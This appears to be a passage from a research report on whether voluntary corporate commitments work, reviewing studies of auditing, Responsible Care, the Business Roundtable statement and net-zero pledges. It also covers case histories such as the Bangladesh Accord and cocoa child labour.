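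Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat readings. They expected these to work best together, since a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus was introduced a year later. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped as soon as the bonus began, but this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised results.

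Better auditing did not lead more plants to report. In both years and both groups, between a quarter and just over a third of plants filed no audit at all. Some had closed or said that the rule did not apply to them, and others risked the penalty. Reforming auditors' pay therefore makes submitted reports more truthful, but a regulator still has to pursue companies that submit none.

### Enforcing a promise in Bangladesh's factories

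In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. The government then required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. Bangladesh enforced its labour laws weakly, but many of the foreign companies that bought clothes there said they would enforce the committee requirement on their suppliers. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 of these buyers, including Walmart and Target, who were members of the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Because the Alliance was already introducing its programmes in stages, Boudreau could randomly choose which factories went first.

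The experiment ran in 2017 and 2018 in 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. In half of them, the Alliance gave committee members a little training and monitored compliance for six months through compulsory reports, phone calls and visits, while the other half waited for the program. All the buyers had already promised to enforce the law, so Boudreau measured the effect of acting on a promise. The experiment cannot show how likely companies are to act on one without a researcher and a timetable, and some suppliers were still waiting four years after the promise.

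Enforcement modestly improved compliance and safety. Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, mainly because committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments, and an index of physical safety and awareness rose by 0.16. Boudreau found no sign that factories cut wages or jobs as a result, and if labour productivity fell at all, it probably fell by no more than 2 or 3 per cent. At the last visit, nine or ten months after the first, the gain in compliance had lasted. The factories with stronger committees were still ahead on safety, but the gap was no longer statistically significant.

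Nearly all the benefit went to factories that were already well managed. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. This fits the point that some members of a voluntary programme break its rules because they do not know how to follow them. Pressure can still improve compliance among suppliers that know how to comply. Boudreau cites research by Amengual and Distelhorst on suppliers to the clothing company Gap, which found that a failing audit grade improved a supplier's compliance if it came with a threat of fewer orders.

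Injuries were harder to measure than compliance, because a stronger committee might prevent accidents but also make workers more willing to report them, and investigating accidents is part of a committee's job. Boudreau therefore compared sources that differ in how much they depend on reporting. At the 62 factories with usable medical clinic records, the share of workers seeking care fell by 15 to 16 per cent. But factories recorded slightly more injuries in the registers they keep for the government, mostly because they recorded more minor ones. An inspector with only the registers might have concluded that the committees had made the factories more dangerous. Deaths and severe injuries were too rare for Boudreau to draw conclusions about them from the experiment.

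In the *Supplement to "Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law"*, Boudreau explains that misreporting biases the results of a randomised trial only if the treatment changes how truthfully people report. A law on incident reporting is meant to change how truthfully companies report. A rise in reported incidents after such a law takes effect is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that products have become more dangerous, and regulators will need a measure that does not depend on companies' own reports.

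## Statistical comparisons of companies that signed with companies that did not

Comparing companies that signed a voluntary commitment with companies that did not requires good data from before the signing. The chemical industry has unusually good data, because American law required plants to report their toxic releases from 1987, two years before the industry adopted its own code. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

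### Responsible Care

The main American chemical trade association adopted the industry's code, Responsible Care, in 1989 in response to bad polls, and made it a condition of membership. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and after the Bhopal disaster most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

The code contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste and releases but chose by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

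King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's releases with the releases expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that joined were larger than the others and better known, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which names they recognised. They also tended to work in dirtier branches, and they released more than other companies in the same branch.

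Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully point to large cuts. But after 1990, the rate at which non-members cut their releases rose by about 11 percentage points a year, while the members' rate rose by only about 2. Membership therefore appears to have slowed a company's progress by about 9 points a year (the difference-in-differences estimate).

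King and Lenox conclude that members did not improve faster than non-members, and they found only weak support for the claim that members improved more slowly. When they looked at releases relative to similar plants and compared each company only with itself over time, members no longer differed significantly from non-members. This test relies on the few companies that joined or left after the programme began, so it could easily miss an effect.

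They also suggest that Responsible Care may have affected companies outside it, by drawing campaigners' attention to them. If so, non-members are a poor guide to what members would have done without the programme. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than non-members did, which would have made members look dirtier at the start.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove the selection effect with instrumental variables, which make a company more likely to join but do not otherwise affect the pollution under study. In an example from an earlier draft, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana may then belong to a member company even though nobody has put pressure on that plant.

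Suppose companies in Dow's position are 40 percentage points more likely to join, and their plants elsewhere pollute 4 per cent more than other companies' plants. If the pressure affects those plants only through membership, then joining must raise a plant's pollution by about 10 per cent, since the whole difference comes from the 40 in every 100 companies that joined because of the pressure.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase offset roughly four years of decline.

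The method fails if pressure on one plant affects the others in some other way. For example, Dow might move its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, raising pollution there whether or not the company had joined. The size of the estimate also changed between versions of the paper. The draft, which had fewer plants, found no reduction in pollution per employee, and only some of its tests showed an increase, of 7 to 9 per cent. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raised pollution by 16 per cent.

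Responsible Care also covered safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66.

The larger estimate is hard to take literally. In the same study, membership prevented 5.75 accidents involving process safety or breaches of the code per 100 plants, yet these are only some of all accidents. Still, members had fewer accidents by both methods. One possible reason is that an accident injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while cutting routine pollution mostly benefits the neighbours. A promise to prevent accidents would therefore cost a company less to keep than a promise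 to cut pollution.

### Does outside verification help?

By 2002, government rules covered 75 per cent of the activities in the original code, up from 13 per cent in 1988, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme. The association responded by making outside certification compulsory from 2005. Auditors from accredited firms had to visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants by the end of 2007, and members had to renew their certificates every three years.

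This change let researchers test verification separately from the rest of the programme. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005. Across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, they found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. A 2013 draft had found signs of a reduction in 2009 and 2010, but not in the earlier years of certification. Those two years followed a sharp fall in industrial output, which may have affected members and non-members differently.

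Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same comparison to 1,136 plants and found no significant effect of certification on the likelihood or severity of accidents. They measured only what certification added, so their result does not contradict the earlier finding that membership prevented accidents.

What the auditors were asked to check may explain these results. They checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but did not require it to meet any emissions level, so an honest auditor could certify a heavily polluting plant. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, auditors measured pollution against a legal limit, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity.

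Studies of other programmes, which Vidovic and colleagues reviewed in the 2013 draft, give somewhat more support to verification. Several found that three American programmes that relied on companies to monitor themselves achieved nothing or did harm: the early Responsible Care, the ski industry's Sustainable Slopes, and 33/50, a government programme on toxic chemicals that ended in 1995. Other researchers have credited voluntary programmes with reducing emissions, but emissions were falling generally during 33/50, and researchers who ignore this trend can mistake it for the programme's effect.

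Most of the evidence on verified programmes concerns ISO 14001. Some early studies found that certified companies cut waste more than others, but two of them relied on surveys probably answered by the managers who had chosen to seek certification. The two most systematic studies in the review, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones. But King and colleagues (2005) found no correlation between certification and emissions reductions.

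The chemical industry modelled its certification on ISO 14001, but the results differed. Companies choose whether to seek an ISO 14001 certificate, and those already improving have the most reason to want one, whereas Responsible Care's members had to get certified or leave their trade association. The favourable ISO 14001 results may partly reflect a selection effect that the two studies did not fully remove. On this evidence, the presence of an outside audit is not a reliable sign that a programme works, at least when the auditor checks a company's procedures and not its results.

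### The Global Compact

The UN Global Compact had no comparable audit. Its designers expected companies to improve by learning from one another and absorbing shared norms. King and Lenox had described the same hope for Responsible Care, whose association held thousands of meetings a year where good performers could help or embarrass poor ones.

Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested whether norms and learning are enough without monitoring and enforcement. They compared members of the UN Global Compact with non-members among about 3,000 American companies between 2000 and 2010. Members did worse than non-members on the more fundamental and expensive aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on more superficial ones. One would expect this if companies value being associated with the UN but think few people will check their conduct.

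Berliner and Prakash used several methods to deal with selection, but it is difficult to rule out that some companies joined because they expected criticism, just before their records got worse. The Compact has members all over the world, but the study covers only American companies, which may join for different reasons from companies in countries where membership is more common.

### The Business Roundtable statement

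The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, had held since 1997 that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In August 2019 it published a statement on the purpose of a corporation, in which 181 chief executives promised to deliver value to all their stakeholders, including employees, suppliers and local communities. A year later the Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, wrote that the companies had "held to their commitments".

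Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, looked for signs of a commitment in more than 600 corporate documents from the two years after the statement. The documents came from the 128 American public companies that had signed it. Most of these companies updated their governance guidelines in that time, but almost none changed how they described the company's purpose. A majority of the updated guidelines explicitly put shareholders first.

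Shareholders also submitted more than forty formal proposals asking 26 of the companies to put the statement into practice, and all 26 companies opposed them. Most said explicitly that signing did not require them to change how they treated stakeholders, and none accepted that it did. The companies continued to tie directors' pay to the share price, and none tied it to the treatment of stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the statement was mostly for show.

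Their study shows what the companies thought they had promised, not how they treated people. A company could raise wages or make its factories safer without changing its guidelines. Companies also have legal reasons to deny that a public statement binds them, whatever their managers intend. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether signers behaved differently from other companies.

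*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared the conduct of 141 signers with that of other companies, weighted to resemble the signers as a group in size and industry. It measured breaches of the law using a database of penalties above $5,000 from more than 50 federal agencies. The signers had broken environmental and labour laws more often than their peers and had paid more in penalties. Their carbon emissions were no lower, and on some measures were higher. They also spent more on lobbying and received more in government subsidies.

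These differences existed before the companies signed, so they don't show that signing made the companies worse. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also looked for improvement after 2019 and found none relative to the peers. Their main comparison is between 2018 and 2020, which leaves little time for a large company to change and ends in the first year of the pandemic. They acknowledge that the signers might improve later.

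Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking instead what investors learn when a chief executive signs. They agree with the critics that the signers did not abandon the principle of putting shareholders first by endorsing the statement. Nearly 70 per cent of the public American signers are incorporated in Delaware, where the courts firmly uphold that principle. But Dammann and Lawrence argue that investors do learn something about the executive's views, including whether the executive thinks that treating stakeholders well makes a company more valuable in the long run.

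They argue that signing is riskier for an insincere executive than for a sincere one. Suppose a chief executive gains 2 units from signing and loses 5 in a scandal over breaking the promise. A sincere executive has a 10 per cent chance of doing something that contradicts the statement, and an insincere one has a 60 per cent chance. If the public notices every contradiction, the expected loss is 0.5 for the sincere executive and 3 for the insincere one, so only the sincere one signs. But if the public notices only a fifth of contradictions, the insincere executive's expected loss falls to 0.6, and both sign, so a signature no longer shows whether an executive is sincere.

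Dammann and Lawrence found evidence that the statement was informative. In 2019 the signers had higher ESG scores than other companies for their treatment of employees and communities, respect for human rights, use of resources and emissions. Signing also predicted further improvement in the scores for employees and communities. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signers were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia. Signers' share prices rose relative to other companies' on the day of the statement, but Dammann and Lawrence warn that this result may be a statistical accident, since share prices tend to move together.

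A selection effect does not weaken this argument, because an investor choosing between two companies wants to know which one treats its workers better, not whether signing caused the difference. Dammann and Lawrence could therefore be right even if the statement did not change how any company behaved. But they would be wrong if signers had treated stakeholders worse than other companies all along, as Raghunandan and Rajgopal found.

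The two studies disagree largely because they measure conduct differently. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signers had higher ESG scores than their peers, but they cite evidence, including their own earlier work, that such scores reflect how much a company chooses to disclose and are not correlated with its emissions or its record of obeying the law. Penalties capture only the violations that an agency finds and punishes, but they are still the better measure because a company has less control over them than over how much it discloses. The withdrawals from Russia are the strongest evidence for Dammann and Lawrence, because leaving a country is expensive and easy for outsiders to see, but the difference was small and concerned one unusual event.

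### Net-zero pledges

A company with a net-zero pledge promises to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero, usually by 2050. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) report in *Corporate net zero targets* that among 1,972 large companies, mostly in industries with high emissions, the number with such pledges rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. They studied whether the pledges changed what companies did in the first few years.

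Even before pledging, the companies that pledged had higher emissions than the others. They also scored about 50% higher on a measure of how well they managed climate issues, which gave points for practices such as linking executives' pay to climate goals. Dietz and Hastreiter therefore matched each company that pledged with a similar one that had not yet pledged, which almost eliminated these differences. They then ran a difference-in-differences analysis on the 906 matched companies.

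Across the roughly 1,600 companies with emissions data, whether or not they had pledged, average emissions fell by about 7 per cent between 2019 and 2023, and emissions per dollar of revenue fell by about 25 per cent. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have made pledging look more effective than the comparison with matched companies does. Companies that pledged may have cut their emissions slightly more than the matched companies, especially two or three years later, but the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a modest reduction from none.

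Revenue is also an unreliable basis for comparing emissions, since an oil company that raises its prices can lower its emissions per dollar without emitting any less. Dietz and Hastreiter therefore repeated the test on about 200 of the largest emitters, for which they had emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel. The estimated reductions were larger but still imprecise, and the sample was too small for matching.

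Changes in management should appear sooner than changes in emissions. Dietz and Hastreiter found no broad improvement after a pledge, partly because companies without pledges were catching up on basic practices. Companies that pledged did improve on some of the more demanding practices, but often began before they announced the pledge. They may have been preparing for it, or they may have pledged because they were already changing, in which case the pledge did not cause the improvement.

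Nearly all the deadlines are decades away, so these results do not show that the companies have broken their promises. Managers may reasonably wait for cheaper technology or clearer government policy. But waiting adds to warming even if every company reaches zero in 2050, because global temperature depends on the total amount emitted along the way.

Other recent studies looked at companies whose targets had been approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether corporate targets fit international climate goals. According to Dietz and Hastreiter, these studies also found strong selection and limited short-term effects. Earlier research on shorter-term targets found that companies were more likely to meet or make progress on demanding targets and on targets that limited total emissions.

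Investors do not seem to reward climate pledges much. *SBTi, Climate Pledges, and Share Prices*, by Inhwan Ko and Aseem Prakash in The Regulatory Review, describes their study of large American companies in the S&P 500 from 2010 to 2023. By February 2024, the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) had approved targets for 132 of these companies. Using three statistical methods, Ko and Prakash found little evidence that joining the initiative affected share prices, however ambitious the target.

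This undermines the argument that investors will make companies keep their climate promises, since a company cannot lose a reward it never received. It also undermines the complaint that such promises harm shareholders. Companies may still gain in other ways, such as by attracting staff or customers, and any effect on share prices could be too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

### Laws, purchases and timing

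A company that cuts its emissions sharply after a pledge may have done so for other reasons. It might have sold a high-emission subsidiary, or its local power company might have switched from coal to wind. In *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) focus on government policy as another possible reason. They compiled the targets of 2,986 American public companies from the companies' own reports and found that many resembled goals that governments had already set. Some companies explicitly tie their targets to policy. Constellation Energy, for example, promises carbon-free electricity by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements".

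Government policy can also hide the effect of a voluntary commitment. Suppose two identical companies each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. One cuts its emissions to 70 tonnes to reduce its carbon tax. The other pays no carbon tax but sets a voluntary target and also cuts to 70. A researcher who compares them without accounting for the tax will find that the target made no difference, although it led the second company to cut 30 tonnes. Matching companies by size, industry and region reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a large company may operate under many governments.

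The choice of data can reintroduce the selection effect. Many studies of climate targets use a survey by CDP, a non-profit that chooses which companies to ask. The companies then decide whether to answer and whether to allow publication. Aldy and colleagues found that the survey omitted many targets in their own database, especially in recent years. Dietz and Hastreiter avoided this problem by using a list of companies that an investor group had chosen largely for their emissions and market value.

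No choice of data or method can show what companies will do in years that have not yet happened. Raghunandan and Rajgopal's main comparison ended a year after the Roundtable's statement. Dietz and Hastreiter's emissions data ended in 2023, before the collapse of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group of banks that had promised to align their lending with net zero. By 2023, a company that pledged in 2021 to reach net zero by 2050 had completed only two of its twenty-nine years, and probably not the most expensive ones.

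## Case histories from business and human rights

A case history can follow a promise for twenty years, long enough for the promise to become expensive to keep. But it has no comparison group, and people are more likely to write up cases that ended badly. The four cases here concern guards at mines and oilfields, audits of clothing factories, building safety in Bangladesh, and child labour on cocoa farms.

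### Guards at mines and oilfields

Under the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, oil and mining companies promise to assess the risk that the people protecting their sites will abuse the local population. A company should consider the human rights record of the police, soldiers and private guards, and whether local courts would punish an abuse. If it supplies equipment, including weapons, it should consider how the guards might misuse it. Companies, governments and campaigning groups belong to the scheme. It had 65 members and observers in January 2021, 32 of them companies, according to Bennett Freeman, one of its founders (*On the 20th anniversary, Bennett Freeman presents his reflections*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2021). The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Activities Report 2025/26* (2026) puts the total at over 75.

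The promise has no legal force. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Governance Rules* (2024) require each member to report to the others every year and allow members to leave at any time. The secretariat publishes a yearly summary but may not name members in it. The summary from the Voluntary Principles Initiative (2019), for example, attributes a remark to "one member of the Government Pillar". Members must also communicate publicly about their efforts at least once a year, and they may publish their own reports. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what a company chooses to publish with what it told the other members.

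Campaigning groups in the scheme wanted stronger checks from early on. After members failed to agree on criteria for taking part, seven groups used Amnesty International's *NGO Response to the Voluntary Principles Participation Criteria* to call for reporting guidelines and investigative panels. Members adopted criteria in 2007, but the dispute over checks continued, and two of the members keenest on checking the companies left in 2013. Oxfam America left in April, citing the lack of progress towards independent assurance after more than ten years of discussion (statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oxfam leaves Voluntary Principles for Security and Human Rights multi-stakeholder initiative*, 2013). Amnesty International withdrew the next month because the scheme had not developed robust ways to hold companies to account (Amnesty International, 2013).

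In 2015 the remaining members agreed that each should give a presentation to "verify" its own efforts. The presentations became compulsory in 2019, and in 2024 the scheme renamed them "implementation reviews", according to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Implementation Review* (2026). The new name is more accurate because the member under review gives the presentation.

Expelling a member is slow and difficult. Under the 2024 rules, a member that neglects its duties usually gets six months to two years to correct the problem. The other members can then declare it inactive, and after two more years they can expel it. If they cannot reach consensus, expulsion needs the votes of three-quarters of the companies present, three-quarters of the governments and three-quarters of the campaigning groups. If 32 companies voted, for example, nine could block the expulsion of another company in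 their industry. An expelled company can reapply after a year.

A newer procedure, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Compliance Review Process* (2026), lets the board recommend expulsion for faults such as knowingly giving false information. It also binds everyone involved to permanent confidentiality. The Initiative removes an expelled company's name from its website, but readers cannot tell from the list alone whether a missing company was expelled or left.

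These rules make it hard to judge whether the principles have reduced abuses. According to *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, a guide by the human rights federation FIDH, the scheme has no system for evaluating how closely individual companies follow the principles. Consultants working for the scheme interviewed companies, officials and campaigners in Brazil and found that companies there applied the principles unevenly. Some companies may well train their guards better because they joined, but readers cannot tell which ones from the scheme's published summaries. Since January 2026, member companies have had to offer a complaints procedure to people whose rights they may affect. This could reveal more abuses, although companies are allowed to run the procedure themselves.

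### Auditing clothing factories

Clothing brands make promises about factories that they usually do not own, and they rely on auditors to check whether the factories comply. Judd and Kuruvilla (2020), in *New academic research finds many audits are unreliable*, examined 40,458 audits and judged about 45 per cent unreliable. Their summary in The Conversation, *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, reports that more than half of 31,652 audits in China and India over seven years were based on falsified or unreliable information. Together, the two figures imply a rate below a third in other countries.

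Unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than reliable ones. A brand that averaged all its audit results would therefore think its suppliers treated workers better than they did. Falsifying records also lets a factory satisfy a buyer whose demands conflict. A buyer that asks for lower prices and faster delivery is in effect asking for longer hours or lower pay, even though its code of conduct requires the opposite.

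Factories gave the auditors much of the false information. Assigning and paying auditors centrally, as in the Gujarat experiment, would help less where a factory shows an honest auditor false timesheets. *Monitoring the Monitors*, a study of supply-chain auditors, also argues that earlier researchers had blamed bias towards paying clients without rigorously examining what else affects which violations auditors record.

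An accurate audit also has little effect if the buyer ignores it. Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, compared two periods in one buyer's programme. While the buyer relied on cooperation, its ratings had almost no effect on suppliers' later compliance. Once its purchasing department threatened to stop buying from suppliers that failed, a failing grade improved compliance by 0.8 standard deviations and made another failure 22 percentage points less likely. Long-term suppliers responded more strongly, but only when they faced a penalty.

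A threat like this gives suppliers a reason to improve their factories, but also a stronger reason to falsify their records. A buyer without independent data might mistake more convincing falsification for improved conditions. Amengual and Distelhorst therefore checked their results against separate data from Better Work, a labour programme run by two international agencies, and still found the improvement.

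### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the factory had been certified under SA8000, a labour standard that requires a safe and healthy workplace. *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, by the campaign group Clean Clothes Campaign, describes a certification process divided among several organisations. Social Accountability International had written the standard, and a related body accredited the firms that issued certificates. One of these firms, the Italian company RINA, certified Ali Enterprises without visiting it. RINA had subcontracted the inspection to another company, which the accreditation body had not approved.

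A federal report found that the factory had no fire alarms and that both exits on the second floor were permanently locked. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Survivors said they had been forced to lie to auditors about their working conditions under threat of losing their jobs.

RINA replied that the factory had complied with the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions must have changed afterwards. This could be partly true, since a manager can unlock a door for an auditor's visit and lock it again the next day. But in that case, the certificate was poor evidence of conditions during the rest of the year. Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* quotes a former head of a local industry association blaming sabotage. Even if sabotage started the fire, it would not explain why the workers could not get out.

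After the fire, RINA blamed the government for failing to follow up on inspections, while the standard's owner and the accreditation body held RINA solely responsible for decisions at the factory. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, none of these three organizations gave the victims any money.

In December 2012 the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, agreed to give $1 million in immediate relief, less than 0.05 per cent of its annual sales, and to negotiate long-term compensation. It paid the $1 million, and bereaved families received about $5,500 each from a fund to which the factory's owners and local donors also contributed. But KiK resisted the long-term compensation, the amount of which was still undecided. By the campaign's account, it argued in July 2014 that the agreement was not legally binding and that it had already done its moral duty. In March 2015 four survivors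 and relatives sued KiK in Germany.

Neither this one fire nor Judd and Kuruvilla's study of unreliable records shows how many certified factories are dangerous. The fire does show that a certificate can pass through several organisations without any of them accepting responsibility for its accuracy. Human Rights Watch warns governments to consider such failures when they write due diligence laws, because companies may offer audits and certificates as proof that they comply.

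### A contract for Bangladesh

The collapse of Rana Plaza in 2013 led two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with clothing brands. The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety* puts the number of signatories at 200, including H&M, Primark and Adidas. The Accord covered 2.5 million workers.

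No law required brands to sign the Bangladesh Accord, but those that did entered into a contract. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* explains that brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs by fixed deadlines and negotiate commercial terms that made the repairs affordable for the suppliers. An ordinary code of conduct lets a brand demand a new fire door while also demanding a lower price. Under the Accord, unions could object to this and take a disagreement with a brand to arbitration, in which private judges settle the dispute.

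Other buyers joined the company-led Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, where some suppliers in Boudreau's experiment waited more than four years for the promised enforcement. The Accord's unions could press for enforcement themselves, and in 2016 they brought claims against two brands. They argued that the brands had not made factories fix hazards on time or ensured that the factories could pay for the work. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records the steps:

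| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July and October 2016 | Unions file the two claims |
| February 2017 | Tribunal of three arbitrators formed |
| September 2017 | Tribunal accepts the claims and keeps the brands' names secret |
| December 2017 | First brand settles |
| January 2018 | Second brand settles, two months before the planned hearing |
| June 2018 | Parties confirm that both brands have met the terms |
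| July 2018 | Tribunal closes the cases |

The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for supply-chain workers, according to IndustriALL. The repair money comes to at most about $13,300 per factory. An IndustriALL official said in *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* that a settlement of this size would have been unthinkable before the Accord. KiK had also signed an agreement after a disaster, but the organisations negotiating with it could not take it to arbitration when it stopped cooperating.

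In the simple model of reputation, a company caught breaking a promise loses only the public's trust. Arbitration gives it another reason to keep the promise. The two brands stayed anonymous and so kept most of that trust, but they still had to settle with the unions. A contract can therefore bind even a company whose customers do not care about factory safety, as long as somebody can bring a claim.

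Bringing these claims took time and money. The unions' lawyers worked without a fee, and the first case lasted two years. The parties had to agree on the procedural rules and the legal seat, and fourteen months passed between the first claim and the tribunal's decision that it could hear the claims. A new version of the Accord took effect in May 2018 and named The Hague and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in advance, which should remove some of that delay.

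Both brands settled, so the tribunal never decided whether they had broken the contract. The two cases also can't show how many other brands paid for repairs to avoid a claim, which may have been the Accord's larger effect. A direct comparison of Accord and Alliance factories would be subject to selection bias, because brands willing to sign an enforceable contract may have already cared more about safety. Brands also signed the Accord after one of the worst industrial disasters in history, so it is weak evidence that companies would accept such terms without one.

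### Child labour on cocoa farms

In 2001, under pressure from Congress, Nestlé, Hershey, Mars and other chocolate companies pledged to eradicate the worst forms of child labour from their cocoa supply (Whoriskey, 2020, *Report finds that chocolate industry still relies on more than a million*). The pledge became known as the Harkin-Engel Protocol, after Senator Tom Harkin and Representative Eliot Engel, who negotiated it.

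The companies missed their first deadline for ending the worst practices, in 2005, and then missed new ones in 2008 and 2010. DW Akademie's *Cocoa farming, cheap chocolate and child labor* describes the next target as a 70 per cent reduction in child labour by 2020, which gave the companies ten more years to meet a weaker goal.

The US Labor Department paid NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to measure the results. For *Assessing Child Labor in West Africa Cocoa Farming*, NORC questioned 2,809 heads of household and 5,552 children in Ivory Coast and Ghana during the 2018–19 harvest. Child labour among farming households in the cocoa regions rose from 31 per cent in 2008–09 to 45 per cent in 2018–19. A 70 per cent cut from the 2008–09 figure would have reduced it to about 9 per cent.

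Cocoa production in the two countries grew by 62 per cent over the same decade, so child labour might have risen even more without the companies' programmes. NORC's *Increase In Hazardous Child Labor In Cocoa Production* (2020) also reports signs in the data from 2015 to 2019 that efforts to reduce hazardous work were beginning to succeed. Without a comparison group, the surveys cannot show how much difference the pledge made. But the companies had promised a result, so the surveys are enough to establish that they did not keep the pledge.

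Ghana's cocoa regulator rejected a leaked draft of the report that had put the number of child workers above 2 million, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Child labour increases over the decade on cocoa farms* (2020). Whoriskey's account of the published report puts the number at more than 1 million. The head of the World Cocoa Foundation, an industry body, nevertheless acknowledged that too many children were still doing dangerous work or work they were too young for.

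Mars responded to the survey by citing the $1 billion it had committed to repairing its supply chain. It told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that child labour was a problem bigger than any one entity. That is a reasonable point about West Africa, where much of the work takes place on family farms, but the companies should have considered it before they promised to end child labour by a fixed date. Engel told a briefing reported by Fortune (2020) that the industry wanted to do "the minimum amount they can get away with".

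Farming families would bear part of the cost of keeping the promise, though they had not made it. A family that stops sending its children to harvest cocoa must hire adults or grow less, and loses income either way unless a buyer pays more for the crop or supports the family in another way. The companies controlled what they paid for cocoa and spent on their programmes, but the protocol gave farmers and unions no contract like the Accord that they could use to demand more of either.

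### Who could act on a broken promise

The cases differ in who could enforce the promise, who checked it and who had to pay.

| | Who could enforce it | Who checked | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Principles | Other members, by expulsion | Other members, in confidence | Member companies |
| Factory audits | The buyer, by ending orders | Private auditors | Mainly factories, unless buyers paid more |
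| Bangladesh Accord | Unions, by arbitration | The Accord's safety programme | Factories, with brands obliged to make repairs affordable |
| Harkin-Engel Protocol | Nobody, beyond public and political pressure | Researchers paid by the US government | Companies' programmes and farming families |

The cocoa companies faced the most independent check of the four and still missed every target, so independent checking is not enough when a bad result has no consequences. The evidence for enforcement is better. Suppliers improved when a buyer threatened to stop ordering, and two brands paid for repairs when unions took them to arbitration. But the tasks were not equally hard, and the cocoa companies might have missed their deadlines even under an enforceable contract. Installing a fire door takes a builder and some money, while keeping children out of the fields may require schools, adult workers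 and a higher income for the whole family.

Defenders of voluntary promises argue that they produced monitoring, data and eventually laws that would not otherwise have existed. Bennett Freeman, a founder of the Voluntary Principles, concedes that much of the criticism was justified but points out that the scheme has survived and grown. Amnesty left the scheme but still uses the principles as a basis for the compulsory due diligence it wants from oil and mining companies. In cocoa, NORC's figures could be compared with the companies' own targets, and NORC credits its study with informing further industry pledges. Laws such as the UK Modern Slavery Act also followed years of promises about supply chains.

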